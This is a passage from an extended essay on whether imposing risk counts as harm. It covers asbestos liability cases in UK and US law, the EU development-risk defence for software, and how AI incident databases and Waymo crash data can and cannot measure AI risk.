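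Even then, the guardian's willingness to pay doesn't show that the risk is itself a harm. Suppose being shot would be as bad for Adam as losing £2 million, and he has a 1 in 20 chance of being shot. A guardian who goes by expected loss would pay up to £100,000 to stop the machine. That sum is the harm of being shot multiplied by its probability. If the risk were a further harm, the guardian should be willing to pay more, and it is hard to see what the extra money would be for.

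### The same shock with different odds

Finkelstein might say that the £100,000 is the harm of the risk. Bowen's main argument is about what happens to this harm when the danger comes true. Suppose someone exposes Ann to a 50 per cent chance of an electric shock, and Ben to a 25 per cent chance of the same shock. If the shock would be a harm of 100 units, we might say that the risk alone harms Ann by 50 and Ben by 25. Then both get the shock. The harms add up to 150 for Ann and 125 for Ben, but most people would say they have suffered equally. The result is even odder if the shocks come from lightning, because then nobody has insulted anyone's dignity.

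Finkelstein and Placani both argue that the outcome absorbs the harm of the risk. Placani compares the risk to a seed that becomes part of the plant, so we don't count it again once the plant has grown. On this view, Ann and Ben each suffer a total harm of 100. But this implies that the shock made Ann only 50 units worse off than if it had missed her, and Ben 75, even though a more likely shock doesn't hurt less.

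Bowen concludes that risk is never harmful, or at most harms the few people who mind being at risk in itself. The case for this is strong, particularly because the harms offered as counterexamples are usually consequences of the risk rather than the risk itself. The sleeper may be terrified when he hears about the revolver, and he may buy a new lock or move house. His fear and expenses are real harms, but they result from his learning about the risk.

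### How can a harmless risk wrong someone?

None of this excuses the man with the revolver. Perry argues that a right can protect a secondary interest because protecting it usually helps protect a core one. We have a right that others not try to injure us, even if a failed attempt does us no harm. Similarly, he says, if someone promises you she will turn a pirouette at a certain time and doesn't, she violates your right even if you never find out and lose nothing.

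However, it is hard to say exactly which risks the right forbids. Making toast has a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, but it doesn't infringe the neighbour's rights. The right could be limited to risks above some threshold, but then it might not forbid an action that will probably harm someone. Smith tests such a threshold with an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond, his one neighbour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harmful exposure. If he tips it into a river, a million people downstream each have a 1 in a million chance. With a threshold between those figures, using the pond infringes the neighbour's right, but using the river infringes no one's. Yet if the risks are independent, using the river has about a 63 per cent chance of harming at least one person.

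McCarthy therefore thinks that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can make this permissible. Smith objects that rights would be worth very little if a wish for toast could outweigh them. McCarthy also suggests that Russian roulette is worse than making toast because the player intends to impose the risk. But suppose a man's toaster is broken, and a stranger offers him toast if he plays roulette on his neighbour. The gun is picked from so many, nearly all of them empty, that the danger is no greater than that of using a toaster. The man wants only the toast, but playing would still be outrageous.

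Smith's solution relies on the normic account of risk, since a fatal toaster fire would need a special explanation but a bullet in the chosen gun would not. Another possible explanation is that everyone, including the neighbour, benefits from a rule that lets people use toasters, but nobody needs a rule that lets people play roulette with a revolver to get toast. On either view, we can explain why the roulette is wrong without claiming that it harmed the neighbour.

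### Which employer's dust?

The law of negligence is mostly consistent with Stephen Perry's view that a risk is not a harm. Yehuda Adar and Ronen Perry (2023) explain in *Negligence Without Harm* that nobody can sue for negligence unless they have suffered harm, however recklessly the other side behaved. A claimant must normally also prove that the negligence more likely than not caused the harm.

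People with mesothelioma, the cancer that asbestos causes, often can't prove whose dust made them ill. More dust means more risk, but no test can identify which dust was responsible. Suppose two employers carelessly exposed a man to equal amounts. For each employer, the probability that its dust caused his illness is 50 per cent, which isn't enough to prove causation. He can therefore lose his case against each employer even if he can prove that one or both of them made him ill.

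Arthur Fairchild breathed asbestos dust while working for more than one employer and died of mesothelioma in 1996. England's Court of Appeal rejected his widow's claim because she could not prove which employer's dust had caused the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, allowed the claim. The judges made an exception to the normal rule and held that it was enough that an employer had carelessly and materially increased the risk of the disease the worker later developed.

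American law had faced a similar problem in *Summers v. Tice*, which Fischer and Ennis discuss in *Causation and Liability*. Two men hunting quail fired carelessly toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both had used the same kind of gun and shot, so nobody could tell whose pellet it was. In 1948 the Supreme Court of California held both men liable unless one could show that the pellet wasn't his. Handfield and Pisciotta point out that under the normal rule, a wrongdoer would benefit from having another wrongdoer beside him.

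The Lords then had to decide how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), one of the workers had breathed asbestos while working for two companies and while self-employed as a plasterer. The judges held, by four to one, that an employer should pay only in proportion to its share of the risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if employers were liable for increasing a risk, then the risk was the damage they had done, and a risk can be divided even though a cancer can't. Lady Hale agreed that the compensation should be divided but maintained that the damage was the disease.

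Parliament reversed the division for mesothelioma less than three months later. Under the Compensation Act 2006, any employer liable under the Fairchild rule must pay the victim in full and can then seek contributions from the others.

The difference is largest when some of the employers have disappeared. Suppose Frank has mesothelioma and his claim is worth £200,000. Three employers carelessly exposed him to the same level of dust, the first for eight years, the second for seven and the third for five. If we measure risk by time, which is only a rough guide, their shares are 40, 35 and 25 per cent. This is what Frank would receive:

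| Rule | All three employers can pay | Only the third can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Normal proof of causation | £0 | £0 |
| *Barker v Corus* | £200,000 | £50,000 |
| Compensation Act 2006 | £200,000 | £200,000 |

If all three employers can pay, *Barker* and the Act lead to the same final result. The third employer pays £50,000 under *Barker*. Under the Act, it may have to pay £200,000 at first, but it can recover £80,000 from the first employer and £70,000 from the second.

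A good argument for *Barker* is that, over many cases, an employer pays for about as much harm as it caused. If a hundred men had Frank's history and his disease, the third employer's dust would probably have caused about 25 of the cases, and the employer would pay a quarter of the damages in all hundred. But if the other firms have closed and left no insurance, Frank goes without the remaining £150,000 under *Barker*, although he did nothing wrong. Under the Act, a company that carelessly endangered him has to pay it. The Act is fairer on this point, though it can make a company pay for far more harm than it probably caused.

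In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court applied the Fairchild rule to a factory that had raised an office worker's risk of mesothelioma by only 18 per cent. The rest of her risk came from asbestos in the general air. The probability that the factory's dust had caused her illness was therefore about 15 per cent (18 in 118), but the company had to pay full damages.

*Barker* still applies to other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), six employers were responsible for 35.2 per cent of the asbestos that a man with lung cancer had breathed. The full claim was worth £175,000, and his family received 35.2 per cent of it, or £61,600.

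Employers in these cases are liable for increasing a risk, but only if the worker has fallen ill. Lord Hoffmann said this in *Barker*, so his description of the risk as the damage is hard to accept. In the invented shipyard, Ray breathed the same dust as Walter and died of old age. If the risk were the damage, Ray would have suffered as much of it as Walter did, but the Fairchild rule would give Ray's family nothing. Lady Hale's description fits the law better, because she treats the disease as the harm and the risk as the basis for deciding who must pay for it.

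### Exposed but not ill

In *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating Co* (2007), the House of Lords considered claims by workers who were not ill. Their employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos, and they had developed pleural plaques, which are patches of thickened tissue around the lungs. Plaques hardly ever cause symptoms and don't turn into cancer, but they show that someone has breathed in asbestos and may develop a disease from it. The men could therefore point to a physical change in their bodies, and they had good reason to worry. Courts had been awarding damages in such cases for about twenty years.

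The Lords rejected all the claims. They held that the plaques had not made the men worse off in any way that called for compensation, and that neither the risk of a future disease nor anxiety about it was enough for a claim, even when combined with the plaques. One man had developed clinical depression after learning about his plaques, but the judges decided that his employer could not have been expected to foresee this. Any of the men could still sue if they later developed an asbestos disease. The Scottish Parliament disagreed with the ruling and in 2009 passed a law that treats plaques as an injury people can claim for.

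The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley, a pipefitter at Grand Central Terminal in New York, worked in asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years. His experts put his added risk of dying from an asbestos disease at between 1 and 5 per cent. He had no symptoms, but he sued the railway for the distress of fearing cancer and for the cost of regular check-ups. The Court held that he couldn't recover damages for distress unless he developed symptoms. In 2003 it allowed railway workers who already had asbestosis to claim for their fear of cancer.

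These decisions don't prove Finkelstein wrong, because the judges in *Buckley* were partly worried about practical matters. They cited an estimate that 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work, and paying everyone who was afraid could use up money that the sick would need. A court could believe that risk is a harm and still refuse to compensate it on practical grounds.

Adar and Perry propose that people should be able to sue anyone who carelessly creates a foreseeable and unreasonable risk, even if no harm follows. They argue that the present law is inconsistent because it imposes a duty to be careful but lets people breach it freely as long as they are lucky. The inconsistency is less serious than it sounds, since the state can punish dangerous conduct without compensating anybody, as it does with drunk driving. Adler (2003) takes nearly the opposite view in *Risk, Death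 and Harm*, arguing that raising someone's risk in the frequency sense should be neither a tort nor a crime if liability in those areas requires harm.

McCarthy's theory, which Handfield and Pisciotta defend, makes existing law seem less harsh on people like Buckley. McCarthy thinks that anyone who imposes a risk owes compensation for it, but can pay in more than one way. A company could immediately give each worker the expected cost of the risk, or it could guarantee full compensation to those who fall ill, which is worth the same in advance. Suppose a hundred workers each have a 3 per cent chance of a disease that would cost them £200,000. Paying everyone £6,000 would cost £600,000, as would paying £200,000 to each of the three workers expected to fall ill. But the immediate payments would mostly go to people who stay healthy, and would leave the sick with far too little.

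The guarantee is better if the company can honour it, but many asbestos companies could not by the time their workers fell ill. It also does little for someone who dies. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a hospital visitor whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation, giving her a small chance of incurable cancer. No sum would make up for an early death, but before the accident she might have accepted the risk for a reasonable price. Paying her that price now would compensate her better than waiting to see whether she dies.

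Buckley's claim for check-ups didn't depend on treating risk as a harm. If a worker needs regular scans because his employer was careless, the cost is a loss to him whether or not he ever gets cancer. The Supreme Court refused to let healthy workers claim a lump sum for this, partly because many already had other ways to pay for check-ups. It left open whether a more limited remedy might be acceptable, such as making the employer pay into a fund that covers scans as workers have them. Some American states do make careless companies pay for medical monitoring.

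## Should a maker answer for dangers nobody could have known?

The employers in the British asbestos cases had been careless, so the judges only had to decide what they should pay for. In the United States, companies that made asbestos products argued that they had not been careless, because nobody could have known when they sold their insulation that it would harm the men who worked with it. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defence. If it is true, a product killed people even though the best evidence at the time gave its maker no reason to expect it.

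### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have. Under strict liability, a maker pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, however careful the maker was. Someone who cuts a thumb on a sharp kitchen knife has no claim, because a knife has to be sharp, but they may have one if the blade comes off its handle.

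Negligence depends on what people could have foreseen, as England's Court of Appeal explained in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). On 13 October 1947, two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, and the spinal anaesthetic left both paralysed from the waist down. The hospital kept its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and some had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, had checked each ampoule for cracks, but like most competent anaesthetists in 1947, he didn't know there could be invisible ones. British doctors first read about the danger in a textbook published in 1951.

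Graham could have revealed the leak just by asking a nurse to add a strong dye to the phenol. Under Judge Hand's test, even a tiny probability of paralysis would have justified such an easy precaution. But Graham had no reason to think that an ampoule could leak after he had checked it, so the judges rejected the men's claims. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that the accident had revealed the danger, so a doctor who ignored it in 1954 would be negligent.

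The ruling was fair to Graham, but it left two paralysed men without compensation. Strict liability can avoid this result because it allows a court to judge the product with later knowledge. In the invented shipyard, each man's probability of dying from the dust was 1 in 1,000 on the evidence of the time and 1 in 10 on the evidence of later studies. Suppose a death costs £200,000 and the maker of the insulation could have supplied effective masks for £1,000 a man. We can compare the cost of the masks with the expected loss they would have prevented, without using the fact that Walter died. On the evidence of the time, that loss was only £200 a man, so leaving the masks out wasn't careless. With later knowledge, it is £20,000 a man, and insulation sold without masks looks defective.

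### The makers' plea in New Jersey

American courts disagreed about whether strict liability should cover dangers nobody could have known. The best-known ruling that it should is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982). The case combined six lawsuits on behalf of 59 workers, including pipefitters and an electrician, some of whom had started working with asbestos in the 1930s. The workers or their families said the makers had given no warning before the 1960s. The makers replied that until then, American doctors had thought asbestos was dangerous only in textile mills, where the dust was much thicker.

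The workers' lawyers asked the court to strike out this defence before trial, and the judges unanimously agreed. They assumed for the sake of argument that the makers' account was true, without deciding what the makers had known.

Earlier New Jersey cases had relieved injured people of having to prove that a maker knew its product was dangerous. Courts instead asked whether someone who did know of the danger would have been negligent to sell the product in that form. The makers argued that this test could assume only knowledge available at the time of sale. The New Jersey Supreme Court answered that the product was unsafe regardless of the state of science at the time. It compared a warning to a seat belt, which makes a car safer without making it less useful. A car without seat belts is therefore defective, even though it may be well worth having.

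The makers also objected that nobody can have a duty to warn of something unknowable. The judges replied that they were deciding only who should bear the cost, not what the makers should have done. This is a good reply, because people can owe money without having done anything wrong. But it makes the missing warning look like a technicality, since nobody could have written one. The court therefore needed another reason to hold the makers liable, and it gave three.

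### Can anyone insure against an unknown danger?

The first reason was that makers can spread the cost of injuries among the people who profit from a product and the people who use it, by buying insurance and adding the premium to their prices. The makers objected that nobody can include an unknown danger in a price. The court conceded that this was partly true and that premiums might rise for everyone, but thought that better than leaving the whole loss with the sick.

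*Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (Panelli, 1991), a later ruling by California's Supreme Court, quotes the legal scholar John Wade, who asked how insurers could calculate such premiums and whether they would offer the insurance. In principle, an insurer doesn't have to know which product is dangerous. If it covers a thousand products and expects one of them to have a hidden danger that will cost £50 million, it can charge each maker £50,000. In practice, it has little evidence of how often hidden dangers occur or how much they cost. The losses also aren't independent, because many companies sold asbestos and the claims against them arrived together. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, the month after the earlier ruling.

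The delay also weakens the argument about prices. People who bought insulation in 1945 paid a price that didn't include the cost of the cancers. By 1982, that cost was falling on shareholders, customers and insurers, many of whom had never profited from the sales. It may still be fairer for them to share it than for a sick pipefitter to bear it alone. But that is an argument for compensating him from a large pool of money, which could just as well be a public fund.

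### Can liability encourage the discovery of the undiscoverable?

The second reason was that liability would encourage safety research. The makers' objection was that no incentive could lead them to discover a danger that was impossible to discover at the time. The New Jersey Supreme Court answered that what science can discover in a given year depends partly on how much industry has already spent on research.

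Some dangers cannot be discovered quickly, however much a maker spends. Lung cancer can take two decades to appear, so a maker that needed a 20-year study of insulation workers in 1955 could not have produced one that year. But the industry could have started one in 1935. A company that expects to pay for any harm that emerges later has a reason to start such studies early and nothing to gain from staying ignorant.

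But if no research could have revealed the danger in time, liability can't encourage companies to find it. It can only make them more reluctant to sell new materials whose effects they don't understand. That reluctance would sometimes be good, but it could also keep useful products off the market. A company that has to pay for unsuspected harms but earns nothing extra for unsuspected benefits will tend to be too cautious. California's Supreme Court worried about this in 1988, when it refused to make drug companies liable for side effects that nobody could have known about.

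The incentive is also weak when the harm takes decades to appear. At 5 per cent interest, a company can cover a claim of £1 million in forty years' time by setting aside £142,000 today. The managers who decide whether to pay for research will probably have retired by then. The ruling itself came too late to influence anyone who sold insulation in 1940.

Negligence law already gives makers a reason to do research, because courts expect them to know what experts in their field know and sometimes to run their own tests. Liability for undiscoverable dangers adds an incentive only where a court would otherwise excuse a company that should have looked harder. Courts may make that mistake quite often when they have to reconstruct decisions from forty years ago.

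Schachtman Law's blog post *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand* criticizes the court for overlooking the employers. The court had called the maker better placed than the factory worker to prevent accidents. But 57 of the 59 workers had been exposed to asbestos while working for three large companies, which could have installed ventilation and trained people to use respirators. If the workers won damages from the makers, their employers could recover some of the workers' compensation they had paid, which reduced the employers' incentive to be careful. This is a good point, but employers can protect workers only from dangers they know about, and the maker is often the best source of that information.

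### Sparing the jury

The court's third reason was practical. To decide whether a danger was knowable, a jury would have to consider what scientists could have found out with the methods of the day, even if none of them did. It might also have to consider what they could have found out if companies had spent a proper amount on research in earlier years. Both sides would hire historians of science to speculate about this, and the judges doubted that jurors would understand the question. They also feared that jurors would start asking whether the makers were to blame.

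These questions are difficult, but courts can't avoid them in negligence cases. The judges in *Roe* established what anaesthetists knew in 1947 from expert witnesses and the medical literature. In New Jersey, according to Schachtman Law, the workers' lawyers had already submitted expert reports on the state of knowledge, which they also needed for their negligence and punitive damages claims. Banning the defence shortens a trial only if the workers drop those claims.

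Hindsight bias gives the court's worry some support, but the bias would make jurors unfair to makers. Ruling against makers in advance is an odd way to prevent that unfairness.

Schachtman Law mentions two later trials in New Jersey in which the workers' lawyers gave up the *Beshada* rule and tried to prove negligence. Both juries found for the makers. A writer who opposes the rule picked these cases, so they don't show how juries usually decide, but they suggest that the result might depend on whether the makers could have known of the danger.

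### The retreat

The New Jersey court soon limited the rule in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (Schreiber, 1984). The decision was unanimous, and the court included three of the judges who had decided *Beshada*. Carol Ann Feldman was born in 1960, and her father, a doctor, often gave her the antibiotic Declomycin until the end of 1963. Declomycin is a tetracycline, a type of drug that can discolour growing teeth, and her teeth turned grey. The manufacturer said that it had not known of this side effect in time to warn her father.

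The court held that a maker has to warn only of dangers that it knew about or should have known about, since users learn nothing from a warning about an unknowable danger. But the court required the maker to prove that information about the danger was not reasonably available. The maker must keep up with research as an expert would and take complaints from doctors seriously. If it learns of a danger after the sale, it may have to warn people who already have the product.

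Feldman's case shows that a maker's liability can depend on the date at which its knowledge is judged. In 1956 a researcher reported that tetracycline built up in the growing bones and teeth of mice. A 1959 article described dark stains on the teeth of 40 out of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had received massive doses. In November 1962 the company itself proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines, but Declomycin carried none until December 1963. The trial judge had considered only what the company should have known in 1960. Schreiber ordered a new trial because the company certainly knew of the danger by the end of 1962 and went on selling the drug without a warning for another year.

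The court restricted *Beshada* to its circumstances without overruling it, and soon confirmed that the old rule still applied to asbestos. A drug company in New Jersey could therefore plead that a danger was unknowable, but an asbestos company could not. The asbestos companies argued that this violated their constitutional right to equal treatment. In 1986 federal judge Bissell, writing for eight of the fourteen judges who heard the case, rejected the argument. He thought that the huge number of victims, the long delay before they fell ill and the many different companies involved justified a special rule.

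That may make the rule constitutional, but only the third of the original reasons still supports it. If spreading costs and encouraging research justify liability for unknowable dangers, they justify it for antibiotics too. The special rule has nevertheless lasted. Albin (2020) repeated all three reasons in *Arthur G. Whelan v. Armstrong International, Inc*, where New Jersey's top court held that companies whose products needed asbestos parts could be liable for failing to warn about replacement parts that other firms had made.

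Louisiana's Supreme Court also rejected the state-of-the-art defence, in *Halphen v. Johns-Manville* (1986). It held that, for some kinds of claim, a maker could be liable even for dangers it couldn't have known about. Two years later, the state's legislature restored the defence. *The Louisiana 1988 Products Liability Reform Act* (Garner, 1990) reports that supporters of the new law hoped more predictable rules would attract manufacturers to a state that had lost 55,000 manufacturing jobs since 1981. Garner doubts that one state's liability law has much effect on where companies build factories or what insurers charge. The legislature's reversal was a decision about economic policy and doesn't show that the court had treated makers unfairly.

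In *Anderson*, California joined the majority of states, which let makers argue in their defence that a danger was unknowable. Carl Anderson had worked as an electrician at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976 and had developed asbestosis. Justice Panelli held that the makers could present evidence for this defence, because otherwise they would become insurers of everyone who used their products. He also feared that makers would protect themselves with warnings so broad that nobody could use them.

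Panelli insisted that this was still different from negligence. Suppose other scientists have shown a product to be dangerous, but the maker's own careful tests found no problem. A jury might find that the maker acted reasonably in giving no warning and so was not negligent. Under strict liability the maker would still have to pay, because users were entitled to know about the danger and decide for themselves. Justice Mosk, who partly dissented, thought the two standards would rarely lead to different results in practice.

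In California, the injured person must show that the danger was known or knowable, whereas *Feldman* requires the maker to show that it wasn't. This matters most for diseases like Anderson's, because after forty years witnesses have died and companies have thrown away their files. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the worker wins only under *Feldman*. The *Feldman* rule is better because the maker is more likely to have had the information and can't benefit from having lost it. Victims of a danger that really was unknowable still get nothing under this rule, but a public fund could help them without pretending that somebody had failed to warn them.

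### What the asbestos industry knew

In *Beshada*, the New Jersey Supreme Court assumed that the makers had been unable to discover the danger, but there is a good deal of evidence that they knew about it. The court mentioned *Hardy v. Johns-Manville* (1981), in which a federal trial judge in Texas concluded that the industry could be said to have known of the danger from the mid-1930s. An appeals court reversed his ruling in 1982, which left companies free to contest that conclusion at trial.

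*Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1984), a legal commentary with the same title as the case, argues that makers shouldn't be liable for unknowable risks. But its notes cite letters between the magazine *Asbestos* and the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, one of the companies sued in New Jersey. The letters tend to show that industry officials knew of the hazards as early as the 1930s. The notes also list medical articles on asbestos and lung disease from 1924 and 1936.

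The makers could reply that these warnings were about asbestosis in textile workers, not cancer in insulation workers. This defence is stronger for mesothelioma, which researchers linked to asbestos only in 1960. It is weak for asbestosis, because after the British inspectors' study of 1930 an American company could have had doctors examine insulation workers in the same way. Precautions against asbestosis would also have reduced the cancers.

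The case was therefore largely hypothetical. If the makers knew or should have known of the danger, the workers could have won by proving negligence, and the judges didn't need to decide who pays for unknowable harm. The ruling still spared sick people from proving what companies knew decades earlier. But the judges' rule would treat a company that hid the danger the same as one that could not have found it. Schreiber hinted at this problem in *Feldman* when he noted that information available early on might have alerted the asbestos makers.

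### Software that its maker still controls

European law has combined strict liability with a version of the state-of-the-art defence, called the development-risk defence, since a 1985 directive. A producer escapes liability if it can prove that scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Countries could exclude this defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a company can't excuse itself by saying that its competitors were equally ignorant.

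Directive 2024/2853 replaces these rules for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume either point as long as it is likely.

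The new directive keeps the development-risk defence, and member states can still exclude it under certain conditions. But it changes the period for which courts consider what was knowable. The maker must now show that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale or while it remained under the maker's control. A maker that can still send software updates still controls the product.

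Suppose a company sells a delivery robot in January 2027 and keeps updating its software. In 2029, researchers discover that robots of this type often fail to recognise people on crutches, a defect nobody could have discovered earlier. In 2030, the robot knocks over a man on crutches. Under the 1985 rule, the company could have argued in its defence that the defect was undiscoverable when it sold the robot. The new rule removes that defence because the defect became discoverable while the company could still correct it. The company would have a better defence if it had sent out an update to fix the defect and the robot's owner had failed to install it.

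An accident in 2028, before the discovery, is harder to judge. The directive doesn't expressly say that the period of control ends with the accident for this purpose. If the period continues, knowledge from 2029 could defeat the company's defence for the 2028 accident, and a danger first revealed by an accident would count as discoverable all along. That would be close to the hindsight Denning warned against. Courts will probably treat the period as ending at the accident, because otherwise the defence would be almost useless to any company that keeps updating its products.

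Liability also does more to encourage safety when a maker keeps control of its product after the sale. An asbestos company that learned of the danger in 1965 could warn people, but it could not remove the insulation from thousands of ships. The robot company can correct every robot within days, so holding it liable for dangers that become knowable after the sale gives it a good reason to keep looking for defects. But it also gives the company a reason to stop supporting old robots, because it is not liable for dangers discovered after it gives up control.

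None of this would help most victims of a new asbestos, because the right to compensation normally expires 10 years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, takes about 40 years to appear.

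## What does an AI system's incident history show?

A company that controls its robots' software has good reason to study what has already gone wrong with its own products and other people's. It can start with the public databases of AI incidents, which contain plenty of evidence about how AI systems fail but very little about how often they do.

### Where the cases come from

People send reports, mostly news stories, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors group those about the same event into one incident. The database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor that searches the world's news automatically.

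The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Alder's collision with the pedestrian was an incident. If the robot had swerved across the same pavement a minute earlier, when no one was there, the swerve would have been a hazard.

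Risk assessors usually use the word "hazard" more broadly than the OECD's monitor does. To them, a heavy robot is a hazard even when it is working perfectly, but the monitor records only events that somebody has written about. Journalists seldom hear about a robot that swerved across an empty pavement, so the monitor probably omits most near misses.

### More incidents at a lower rate

Suppose two chatbots answer questions about medicines. One is famous and the other is obscure, and these are their invented records for one year:

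| | Famous chatbot | Obscure chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 600 million | 6 million |
| Conversations that harmed someone | 1,200 | 60 |
| Harms per million conversations | 2 | 10 |
| Harms that reached a database | 480 | 3 |
| Reported harms per million conversations | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The database shows 480 incidents for the famous chatbot and 3 for the obscure one, although a conversation with the obscure one is five times as likely to harm someone. Dividing by the number of conversations doesn't fully correct this. The famous chatbot still looks worse, because journalists covered 40 per cent of its harms and only 5 per cent of the other's. The number of incidents in the database depends on three things:

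reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × proportion reported

For this reason, Abraham's group argues that such databases can't measure risk without further information about exposure and reporting. A rise in reports may mean that a technology has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that the press has become more interested in it. For example, *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) collected 346 incidents from the AIAAIC database for the 18 months to October 2024, and 1,688 for the next 20 months. The monthly number more than quadrupled, but we can't tell from that alone whether a typical use of AI became more or less dangerous.

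Abraham and colleagues tested how misleading the record in the AI Incident Database (AIID) can be by comparing it with a better one. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days and their total miles every year. Between 2019 and early 2025, companies reported up to 22 collisions a month, while the AIID never gained more than four driverless-car incidents in a month. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The two sources indicated the same phase in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance.

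They also found that the number of AIID incidents stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles fell. They conclude that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the incidents. But if the rate hadn't changed, chance would have produced a trend at least that strong about 27 per cent of the time, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the cars became safer, though it is good evidence that media counts are misleading.

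As a remedy, they propose that a panel of experts interpret the incidents using their knowledge of the industry, much as public health officials declare the phase of an epidemic from incomplete data. In a trial, the researchers used AIID reports to work out when Waymo and its rival Cruise started driving in California and when Cruise stopped. These dates help identify jumps in exposure. But the researchers assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the method would probably miss a bad software update.

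For most AI systems, nobody has a good measure of exposure. In a second case study, on deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio), the same researchers used the popularity of eight software projects among programmers as a substitute for the number of fakes people made. Exposure to general-purpose chatbots is hard to measure for another reason. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what such a model can do depends on the context, the user's instructions and the tools connected to it. If we count conversations, a million requests for recipes are the same exposure as a million requests for medical advice, even though the opportunities for harm are very different.

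### Which past incidents apply to a new product?

A firm planning a chatbot for patients can learn from an incident without knowing how often such incidents happen. If another chatbot recommended a dangerous dose because it confused two units, the firm can test its own chatbot for the same mistake. But finding the relevant cases among thousands is difficult.

Tang and colleagues built RiskLens, which compares a new product with 2,034 past incidents on eight features, including the type of AI, the industry, the intended users and the kind of output. It gives each incident a weighted score based on how closely these features match and how similar the written descriptions are, then shows the user the highest-scoring incidents. A language model then writes scenarios of how something similar could happen with the new product.

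Twenty-one people familiar with AI tried the system and pointed out considerations it had missed, so the researchers added 13 more features, including existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and applicable laws. Safeguards matter a great deal because they can affect whether two systems share a weakness. Suppose a delivery robot hits a man in dark clothes because its camera works badly at night. A warehouse robot with the same camera may have the same weakness despite belonging to another industry, while a delivery robot that also has a laser scanner may not, even if it serves the same customers on the same streets.

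In paired comparisons, a language model acting as judge preferred the original system's recommendations to those of a generic one 86 per cent of the time. The expanded system won 91 per cent of its comparisons, under criteria that the researchers had revised to include the users' concerns. Training also relied on relevance ratings from another language model. The researchers checked a sample of the judge's decisions against human opinion, but they didn't test whether the products later failed in the ways that RiskLens suggested. A better test would use products from 2024, withhold all later information, and check whether the recommended incidents resembled the products' later failures.

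RiskLens also rates how likely a similar failure is in the new product. This rating is best treated as a judgement of plausibility, because it isn't based on a known number of uses.

### Crashes per mile

Driverless cars are the favourable case for judging risk from incident history, because at least one company, Waymo, publishes how far its cars travel with nobody at the wheel. Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities, and federal rules require it to report its crashes, so few injuries are likely to be missing from its record.

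In September 2026 Waymo published its latest comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million miles in five urban areas up to the end of June. The human figures come from police records for the same areas, with more weight on the places where Waymo drives most. These are the numbers of vehicles in crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
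|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row rests on only 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could easily have made that number 1 or 7. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range from a method that captures the true value 95 per cent of the time. If we treat the human rate as exactly known, the interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85 to 99 per cent. For crashes with any injury, the counts are 183 and about 1,024, which gives a narrower interval of about 79 to 85 per cent. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections after 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87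 to 99 per cent.

These intervals allow for chance but not for mistakes in the comparison. People don't report all their crashes to the police, so Waymo assumed that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported and raised the human rate to match. That figure is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Even without this correction, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo's 183 would be 74 per cent fewer.

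An independent study found a similar but smaller effect. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It included only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The result varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

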